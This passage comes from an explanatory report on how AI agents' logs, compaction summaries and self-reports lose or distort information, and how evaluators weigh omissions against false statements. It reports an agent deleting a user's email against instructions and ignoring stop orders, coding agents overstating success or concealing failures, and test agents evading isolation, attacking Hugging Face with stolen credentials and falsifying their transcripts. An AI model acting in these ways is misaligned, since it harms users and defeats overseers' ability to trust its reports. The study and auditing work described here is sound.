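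Article 12 sets no retention period for the logs, but Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short if an incident comes to light a year later.

None of these record-keeping duties apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. These include systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is August 2, 2028. Many agents won't count as high-risk, because the classification depends on what people use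 them for. More detailed logging standards may fill some of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues list an international standard at the final-draft stage and a European one awaiting approval.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a police report from the transcript. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that the report is accurate and adds it to the police records, but the system discards the first draft.

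In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor the edited versions. If the final report contained a false statement, nobody could tell whether the AI or the officer had introduced it. A police chief also couldn't find out how often officers corrected the drafts. EFF quotes an Axon manager as saying the company did this by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

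In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One follows the existing practice of saving only the final, approved report. Officers remain responsible for its content. EFF rejects the comparison because a Draft One report has two authors, while a report typed by an officer has one. EFF's argument is stronger if the aim is to measure the AI's errors, since that requires the text the AI wrote. The recording matters more than the draft for deciding whether the final report is true.

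California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which came from SB 524 and took effect in January 2026, now requires an agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from. After the bill passed, EFF wrote that either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

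Axon chose to change the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes an option to keep the original draft, with a release date of December 2025. The option is off by default. These are the main things an investigator might want:

| Material | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|
| Camera recording | Yes, until the agency's evidence rules allow deletion |
| Details the officer speaks or types in before drafting | No, only the fact that the officer gave some |
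| Original AI draft | Only if the agency turns the option on |
| Officer's edited versions | No, only the final report in the police records |
| Who requested a draft, and from which recordings | Yes |

The details an officer adds are a less obvious gap than the draft. They are part of the source, but they aren't saved. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, the officer may have typed it in or the AI may have invented it, and an auditor can't tell which from the draft alone. An agency can even let officers generate a report without a recording, from their spoken or typed account. An auditor then has no source to check the draft or the report against.

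Agencies can set the original draft to be deleted automatically along with the footage. Axon advises against this if an agency has to keep reports longer than evidence, which the California rule could require. Section 13663 requires a record that identifies the footage, but doesn't itself require the agency to keep the footage.

The California law also treats false statements and omissions differently. The officer has to sign that the facts in the report are true and correct. That covers false statements, but an officer could truthfully sign a report that left out a witness. Keeping the first draft would show the omission only if the AI had included the witness and the officer then deleted the mention.

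Axon's Draft One has optional safeguards against careless review. It can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. It can also require them to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleting an absurd sentence shows that the officer read that part of the draft, but doesn't show that anyone compared it with the recording. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting any errors.

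### The case against recording everything

A complete log contains whatever the agent reads. If the agent works with patients' files, the log holds a second copy of them, possibly with weaker protection than the originals. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore recommends selective logging and controlled access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting the purposes for which people may open the log, and managing how long it is kept.

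Developers can sometimes replace private content with a *hash*, a short code that changes if the content does. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the mail gateway stores a hash of each attachment, which is enough to show that the agent sent the file a person had approved. The hash wouldn't show what the file contained, so an investigator would still need the file to find out which patients' data had leaked.

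The size of a log depends heavily on how developers write it. An agent typically sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 400,000 tokens, but the inputs to the model add up to about 40 million. A harness that stores every input in full therefore keeps about 100 times as much text as one that stores each new piece once and refers back to it. Both logs contain the same information, provided the agent never shortens or rewrites its history.

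Recording also takes time, though apparently not much. Nian and colleagues describe a component that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, then writes a signed entry. The component added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

No one will read most of what a log contains. A thousand runs of 200 steps produce 200,000 entries, and reading each for ten seconds would take about 556 hours. This volume is a reason to make logs searchable and to use summaries and automated flags, but it is a weaker reason to record less, because an investigator can filter out irrelevant entries later.

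A log is of little use if nobody can search it. EFF found that the police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000, but only because it required each report to include a disclosure with the product's name, and staff could search for that name. Axon's current guide describes a usage report covering all of an agency's officers.

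Organizations that run AI systems will tend to keep too few records if the choice is left to them, because they often bear the burden of storing logs that benefit someone else. For example, a police department pays to store drafts and may have to hand them over in court, while a defendant may need them. But a rule to keep everything would expose the people in the recordings, who usually had no say in the matter.

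A sensible compromise is to set different logging rules for different kinds of action. An agent's emails, payments, deletions and permission changes could each get a full entry, with a matching record in a system the agent doesn't control. Developers could log only a sample of routine file reads, though they would then sometimes not know which files an agent saw before it leaked something. They could also delete bulky contents sooner than the entries that describe them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if none has happened yet.

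## What is lost when AI models summarise agents' histories and test transcripts?

Even when a raw log is complete, decisions often depend on a shorter account of it. An agent that runs out of room for its history continues from a summary, a user typically reads only the agent's final report, and an evaluator with a thousand transcripts has a model read them.

### How compaction works

A language model works only from its current input, which has a maximum length called the *context window*. During a long task, the agent's instructions, commands and results gradually fill this window. The harness then prompts the model to summarize its work so far and replaces the history with that summary, a process called *compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most agents do this when the window is about 90–95% full.

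*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model is told to write a concise summary covering progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and any critical data. The summary should therefore include the user's rules, but it has to fit them in alongside everything else.

An omission from this kind of summary has a more direct effect than one from a medical note. A doctor with an incomplete note can still ask the patient or follow standard practice, but an instruction such as "don't delete anything without asking" usually affects an agent only while the instruction is in its input. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever compaction discards doesn't reach the model later in the session. If the summary includes the goal of clearing an inbox but omits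 the instruction, the agent has no particular reason to ask before deleting emails. The raw log may still contain the instruction, but the agent doesn't normally reread the log.

Long tasks can need many compactions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each summary is the agent's only record of the steps it covers and the model writes the next summary from it. An instruction left out of one summary stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere, such as in a file.

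### How many instructions survive?

Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or derive the new program from the old one. These three rules against cheating appear only in the first message. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether each compaction summary still contained the rules.

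On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of repetition, because only runs with many compactions have a thirtieth summary. The models that compacted most therefore have more weight in that average, and they also had more chances to lose a rule.

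The losses would be easy to miss in ordinary test scores. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 led to many more compactions but had no measurable effect on the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover the state of its work by rereading its files. Those files contain the half-finished program but not the rules, so rereading them would not recover a rule that the summary left out.

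The agents that cheated on ProgramBench started before the first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries don't explain why they cheated. The researchers suggest that cheating may have led agents to leave the rules out, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to put it in the summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. A model judged which of these instructions were in the next summary.

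| Kind of instruction | Share omitted from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

A second judge, from a different family of models, put the overall loss at 24.5%. Which instructions are lost matters more than the exact rate, because a user will probably notice if the program lacks a feature, but a missing prohibition has no visible effect until the agent does the forbidden thing.

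These losses come from a single compaction. If later compactions had the same loss rates, 83% of the instructions about what to build would survive three compactions, but only 25% of the prohibitions. The real figures might be higher, because an instruction that survives once may be one the model tends to keep.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses. The researchers inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% of the instructions survived one compaction. Repeating an instruction, marking it as important or placing it near the end usually helped, but instructions still didn't survive reliably. They also tested 126 constraints that were already in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

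The models and methods used probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and some of their methods were crude, such as keeping only the last five turns. Their one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the test. Many of the inserted instructions may also have had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which could make them easier to drop.

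A separate list of instructions worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction to the list, which the researchers attached to the compacted history. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the inserted instructions. When the researchers asked a model to choose between a permitted response and a forbidden one, it chose the permitted one 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a list also needs to be checked for commission errors, because it may still include an instruction that the user has withdrawn.

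### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it “don’t action until I tell you to”. According to her post, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's earlier history is replaced with a summary, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting email. Her screenshots show that it carried on while she sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m.

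Yue's posts are first-hand evidence that the agent acted against her instruction, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. In a later post, which appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

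According to Fortune, Yue had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, more testing on it would not have revealed the problem. Anyone testing an agent meant for long tasks therefore needs some runs long enough to include several compactions.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act without approval. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions.

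| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, if the user repeats the instruction | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived compaction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the instruction seems to make deletion much more likely. The evidence is a little weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the sessions came from 20 random seeds, each run with five versions of the message telling the agent to continue.

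Repeating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion. One reason may be that the summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The summary both omitted the user's instruction and changed the task, and restoring the instruction doesn't correct the false description.

### What agents report about their own work

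Agents usually write a report for the user after finishing a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this report often becomes the main account of what the agent changed, and that people and other agents build on it. The study collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common category, at 69.3%.

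This method is more likely to catch errors that users can notice. A user can easily test a claim that a program works by running the program, but is less likely to ask about a failed test that the report doesn't mention. An agent might also admit to an error it didn't make just because the user objected.

*AgentSWE* (2026) includes two tasks in which coding agents had to create or improve other agents. For these tasks, it compared each final report with the log of actions, the delivered files and the feedback from testing. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

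GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. The program may have worked, but the agent had no evidence that it did, so the claim is a commission error.

An admission of failure seems more trustworthy than a claim of success. There were no contradictions in 21 reports, but the true rate could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. In a third task, the researchers found that the delivered agents' claims about their own actions were contradicted in 13 of 33 runs. Each run covered several test cases and was counted if it contained even one contradiction, so the rate per claim is lower.

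Developers also look for this problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's system cards, which report on a model's tests and risks, include scores for how its Claude 5 models do on false claims of completion. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from *subagents*, the helpers an agent delegates work to, without checking them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work.

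The same paper cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. This figure is a share of episodes, not of sessions, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work.

Most of these measurements start from a claim in the report, so they detect false claims of success better than omitted failures. Testers can check for omissions by deliberately causing a failure, because they then know at least one fact that an honest report has to include. The paper describes a study by Guo and colleagues in which broken tools, missing files or misleading sources made the tasks impossible. The agents concealed the problem and reported success.

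Compaction may cause some false reports. If a summary records planned tests as completed, the final report will probably repeat the error, because the agent no longer has the original history. An evaluator who accepts the report without checking the log credits the agent for work it didn't do. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that training on such feedback may reinforce false reporting.

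### How models read transcripts

Checking reports against logs by hand takes too long when a single transcript runs to millions of tokens, so evaluators use *scanners*, which search transcripts for particular events or kinds of behavior. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that combines several scanners:

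1. It numbers each of the agent's outputs, so that every finding has a place on one timeline.
2. Ordinary code extracts what the transcript records directly, such as compactions, messages from people and the number of tokens used.
3. A judge labels what the agent was doing, using categories that the evaluators defined beforehand.
4. The tool draws the timeline and links each label to the output it came from.

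A reader can get an overview of a run and check any label against the transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making scanners cite the relevant passages, for example by line number, because this reduces false claims and makes human review easier. Like links in medical summaries, these citations help less with omissions.

The guide also suggests saving money by stopping a scanner at its first match. This is enough to show whether the agent ever refused a task, but not how often.

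Pilditch and colleagues tested their tool on a run of almost 13 million tokens in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The judge labeled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, compared with 56 as reflecting. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, but each output got only one main label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging step would have gone unlabeled. The tool also classified subagents, which generated 89% of the tokens, by their instructions rather than their actions. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that a behavior was absent.

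The judge labeled every output five times and gave 81.7% of them the same research label each time. This shows that the labels are fairly repeatable, but not that they are correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Pilditch and colleagues note that testing correctness would require human labels, which they didn't have for this run.

### Comparisons with human readers

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compares scanners with human graders, who rated a sample of transcripts for several kinds of flaw. The scanners were generally more likely to flag the transcripts that the graders considered worse, but performance varied a lot between models and between flaws. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for tool failures, its flags had almost no relation to the human ratings.

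*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which looks for answers that don't follow from a model's stated reasoning, also found that the choice of judge made a large difference. One judge reliably followed the required format but missed many cases, especially subtle ones, so correctly formatted output is not evidence of good recall. A scanner that works for one question may also fail on another, so each combination of model and question needs its own comparison with human readers.

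Evaluators can combine two scanners to reduce missed faults or false alarms, whichever worries them more. Suppose each scanner flags 70% of the faulty transcripts and 5% of the sound ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging a transcript when either scanner does raises the detection rate to 91% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 9.75%. Flagging it only when both do lowers the rates to 49% and 0.25%. Real scanners tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit of either rule will usually be smaller.

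### When serious events are rare

When serious events are rare, most flags can be false alarms, so evaluators have to weigh extra detections against the time spent checking. Suppose a log contains 100,000 actions, of which 20 are serious, and an evaluator can choose between two flags:

| | Sensitive flag | Strict flag |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
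| Serious actions flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Serious actions missed | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless actions flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| All flags | About 1,018 | About 112 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 10.7% |

If each flagged item takes two minutes to check, checking takes about 34 hours with the sensitive flag and less than four with the strict one. The extra 30 hours would uncover six more serious actions, or about one every five hours.

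A second check can improve on both. Suppose a more careful judge rereads the 1,018 flagged actions and keeps 95% of the serious ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A person would then check about 117 flags, 17 of them serious. This is nearly the same amount of work as with the strict flag, but it catches five more serious actions. The calculation assumes that the second judge doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

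It is also hard to measure how many serious events a flag misses when those events are rare. With the sensitive flag, only two of nearly 99,000 unflagged actions are serious. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would contain 0.02 serious ones on average, so an evaluator who read the sample and found none would learn almost nothing about the flag's detection rate. To estimate that rate, the evaluator would have to plant serious events, as with missing entries in a log.

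### How METR read the Hugging Face record

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

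The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using free credits worth roughly $400,000. The researchers ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions.

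The researchers read many messages and selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of it. Summarizing the transcripts reduced the reading but still left more than three people could manage.

#### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR looked for the agents that had written messages on the board. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could identify who wrote only three. OpenAI later identified who wrote six of the 15 with a more detailed search, and estimated from a larger sample that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

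OpenAI then provided a larger set of transcripts, based on a simple search for any use of the board. METR repeated the test with 100 random messages and found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and the likely agent in six more. The remaining message had no author in the set, so the true share of messages whose authors are in the set could be as low as about 95%. Some transcripts end early or have gaps, so METR estimates that they contain slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere.

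This check worked because the board was a second record of the same events.

#### What the searches missed

During their last visit, METR's researchers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In one case, the transcript appears to show a harmless command, but the output came from a hidden command that ran in its place. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A search designed to find falsified transcripts found clear evidence in 96, about 7% of the total. That number is a minimum, because the search still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it can't rule out subtler ones.

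The wording of a search also affected the results. In the final search, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real cases.

#### Errors by the analysis agents

The agents that read the transcripts both left out information and made false statements. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

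The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the incident, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The second reading, by the same model, made the account worse, and a shared mistake like this would undermine a two-stage check.

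GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have detected lies. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

METR's findings about what the agents did are more reliable than its findings about what they didn't do. A researcher can open the transcript to check whether an agent falsified a command. But the finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans depends on how many cases the searches missed, and METR warns that there could be much clearer examples of this behaviour, especially if they occurred only a few times.

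## How should an evaluation weigh omissions against false statements?

METR's looser searches flagged more transcripts, while stricter ones risked missing real cases. How strict a search should be depends on how much harm a missed fact does compared with a false statement.

### The cost rule

Suppose a scribe has picked up what might be a mention of a penicillin allergy, and the probability that the patient really mentioned one is *p*. If the note includes the allergy, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If the note leaves the allergy out, the expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Including it is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which gives

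$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is five times as bad as a false entry, the threshold is 1/6, or 0.17, and all ten candidate statements discussed earlier (with probabilities from 0.95 to 0.2) belong in the note. If a false entry is five times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.83 and only three belong. The table shows the expected loss for each note, counting the less serious error as 1.

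| Statements kept | Equal costs | A miss costs five times as much | A false entry costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (0.85 or above) | 3.8 | 17.8 | 5.0 |
| Seven (0.5 or above) | 2.6 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| All ten | 3.8 | 3.8 | 19.0 |

To apply the rule, an evaluator only needs to know how bad a miss is relative to a false entry, and a rough ratio is often enough. An evaluator who thinks a miss is between three and seven times as bad as a false entry would set the threshold between 0.25 and 0.13. The choice of threshold within that range changes the decision on only one of the ten statements.

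The relative weight of omissions and false statements should depend on the statement, so a single confidence threshold for including statements won't suit a whole note. Missing an allergy usually does more harm than recording one that doesn't exist, so a note should include an allergy even at low confidence. Including an instruction to double a dose should require high confidence.

The harm assigned to each type of error should also reflect how often reviewers catch it. Suppose a false statement does 10 units of harm if nobody notices it and an omission does 6. Based on severity alone, the threshold is 0.63. If reviewers catch 60% of the false statements but only 10% of the omissions, the expected harm falls to 4 for a false statement and 5.4 for an omission. Omissions then carry more weight than false statements, and the threshold falls to 0.43.

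So far, true statements have carried no penalty, but every extra sentence takes time to read and makes the others harder to find. If each statement carries a reading penalty *r*, the threshold becomes (C_false + *r*) / (C_false + C_missed). With a penalty of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false entry and 1 for reading, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and the note keeps eight statements instead of ten.

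This works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If only half of the statements to which a model assigns a probability of 0.9 are true, the rule will include far too many false ones.

### Marking a statement as uncertain

A scribe can also include a doubtful statement, mark it as unconfirmed and link it to the relevant part of the recording. If the reader always follows the link and corrects any error, the cost is just the cost of checking, *c*, whether or not the statement is true. Marking is then the cheapest choice when

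$$\frac{c}{C_{\text{missed}}} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{C_{\text{false}}}$$

Take the case where the penalty is 5 points for a false entry and 1 point for a miss, and suppose the penalty for a check is a third of a point. The scribe should include the 0.95 statement without a mark, mark the seven with probabilities from 0.9 to 0.4, and leave out the last two. The expected penalty falls to about 3.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the best note without marks.

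Marking an uncertain statement loses its advantage over omitting it if readers don't check. For a statement that has a 0.5 probability of being true, the average penalty is 0.5 for omitting it and 0.33 for marking it. But if the reader checks only half the time and otherwise believes the statement, the average penalty for marking it rises to 1.42. It would be lower if the reader stayed cautious when not checking, but few readers open links, and they may learn to ignore warnings if a note contains seven of them. An evaluation of a product that marks uncertain statements should therefore measure what readers do with the marks.

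A flag on an agent's log is mostly a request to check, so it can have a much lower probability threshold than a statement in a summary. If a check takes two minutes and a missed serious event would take 1,000 minutes to fix, a monitor should flag anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being a serious event.

### What the F measure assumes

Many evaluators use F<sub>β</sub> instead of choosing costs, but the formula has costs built in. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rearranges it to show them. For a record with no altered facts,

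$$1 - F_\beta = \frac{\beta^2 \times \text{missing} + \text{added}}{\beta^2 \times \text{facts in the key} + \text{statements in the record}}$$

The numerator is the total penalty for the errors, and the denominator includes the length of the record. This is a problem because an added statement is an error, but it also lengthens the record, which makes every other error count for less.

This changes the threshold for including a statement. The formula implies that adding a statement raises F<sub>β</sub> on average only if its probability of being true is above F<sub>β</sub> / (1 + β²). For a nearly perfect record and β = 2, that threshold is about 0.2, the same as the cost rule gives when a miss is treated as four times as bad as a false entry. For a record with an F2 of 0.5, it is 0.1. A scribe trying to maximize F2 would therefore accept weaker evidence for an allergy when the rest of the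 note was bad, even though a false allergy would do the same harm.

The weighting can change which system ranks first. *RealVuln* (2026) tested software that scans code for security flaws and ranked the scanners by F3, which counts a missed flaw as heavily as nine false alarms. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 | False alarms per 100 real flaws |
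|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 0.388 | 0.809 | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.785 | 0.498 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 14 |

Claude is ahead on F1 and Kolega.Dev on F2 and F3. Per 100 real flaws, Kolega.Dev finds 31 more and raises 114 more false alarms, or 3.7 for each extra flaw. It is therefore the better choice if missing a flaw costs more than 3.7 false alarms. But F<sub>β</sub> starts to favor it at β = 1.3, when a miss counts for only 1.7. Between those two values, F<sub>β</sub> picks the scanner with the higher total cost. (The comparison is rough, because Claude's results cover 23 of the 26 code collections.)

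F scores also depend on how common serious events are. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a version of the formula that makes this explicit. A monitor that detects 90% of serious events and flags 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 if one event in ten is serious, but 0.15 if one in a thousand is. Comparing F scores from two logs therefore requires knowing how common serious events are in each.

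Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that flawed assumptions make the measure unsuitable in most contexts. That seems too harsh when similar systems are compared on the same test and all errors matter about equally. But errors rarely matter equally in a medical note or an agent's log. If the answer key has 20 facts, a note that omits only a penicillin allergy has an F2 of 0.96, while a note that omits only three details about the patient's commute has an F2 of 0.88. No choice of β would give the first note the lower score, although its omission is more dangerous.

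### Four ways to combine errors

Suppose an evaluator tests three scribes on 100 notes each and gets these results:

| Scribe | Serious omissions | Minor omissions | Serious false statements | Minor false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 70 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 75 | 9 | 20 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum of omissions and false statements. With equal weights, A ranks best with 58 errors, compared with 93 for B and 106 for C. But A also has the most serious omissions, and its total is low mostly because it makes fewer minor errors.

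A severity-weighted sum corrects this. If a serious error counts as much as ten minor ones, B wins with the lowest score, 165, against 175 for A and 205 for C. Of the four methods, this is closest to the cost rule, and it also lets an evaluator weight serious omissions and serious false statements differently. But B beats A only if a serious error counts for more than eight minor ones, and few people could defend choosing ten over seven. When the winner depends on such a choice, the evaluator should report the range of weights for which each scribe wins.

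If each type of error has its own limit, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. If the limit is five serious omissions and five serious false statements per 100 notes, only B passes. This method doesn't rank the systems that pass, and it treats five errors very differently from six. It also needs a large sample. If B's four serious omissions were in four different notes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so 100 notes are too few to show that it meets a 5% limit.

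The last method is to limit one error and minimize the other. With a limit of ten serious false statements, C wins because it has the fewest serious omissions. With a limit of five, B wins, and with a limit of two, A does. The method doesn't require expressing both errors in the same units, but the limit decides the result, so an evaluator who sets it after looking at the scores can choose the winner.

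Minimum standards and severity weights work well together. The minimums rule out systems that nobody should use, and the weighted sum ranks the rest.

### The Ontario audit

A government procurement in Canada shows how badly a total score can work without minimums for its parts. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 AI scribes for doctors and other health workers to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

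Vendors first declared that their products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors out of 530 points, and any vendor with at least 371 passed. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points (4%), and a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). No criterion at this stage had a minimum score.

The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy and 405 overall, so a vendor with average scores on everything else would have passed by 22 points even with zero for accuracy. With the same total and pass mark, accuracy would have had to be worth more than 159 points, rather than 20, for a zero to disqualify a vendor with perfect scores on everything else. A minimum score for accuracy would disqualify that vendor without changing the weights.

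The accuracy test consisted of two simulated consultations. Medical professionals compared each vendor's notes with the recordings and found errors in the notes of all 20 approved products:

- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or a finding of "no masses".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

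The audit's summary chart uses the six for incomplete information, next to the nine and the twelve. This makes omissions look like the rarest problem in the chart, although 17 of the 20 products had at least one omission.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each product makes an error. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes themselves. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

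The Auditor General of Ontario recommended higher weights and minimum scores for accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights, saying its mandatory and technical criteria together gave these matters enough weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases, but said this was to emphasize security and privacy, so accuracy may not get one. Even with a minimum for accuracy, a product that invented nothing could pass while omitting a great deal if a single score covered both omissions and false statements.

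### Separate limits with a guarantee

*CARE* sets a separate limit for each kind of error and then minimizes the amount of text a clinician has to check. It doesn't change the summary. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 labels a set of example documents, called the calibration set. It decides whether the source supports each summary sentence, and whether each source sentence is important and covered by the summary. A summary written by a person guides its judgment of importance. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover is an omission.
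2. A cheaper judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the same sentences for support, importance and coverage. It answers five times for each, and the system averages the answers.
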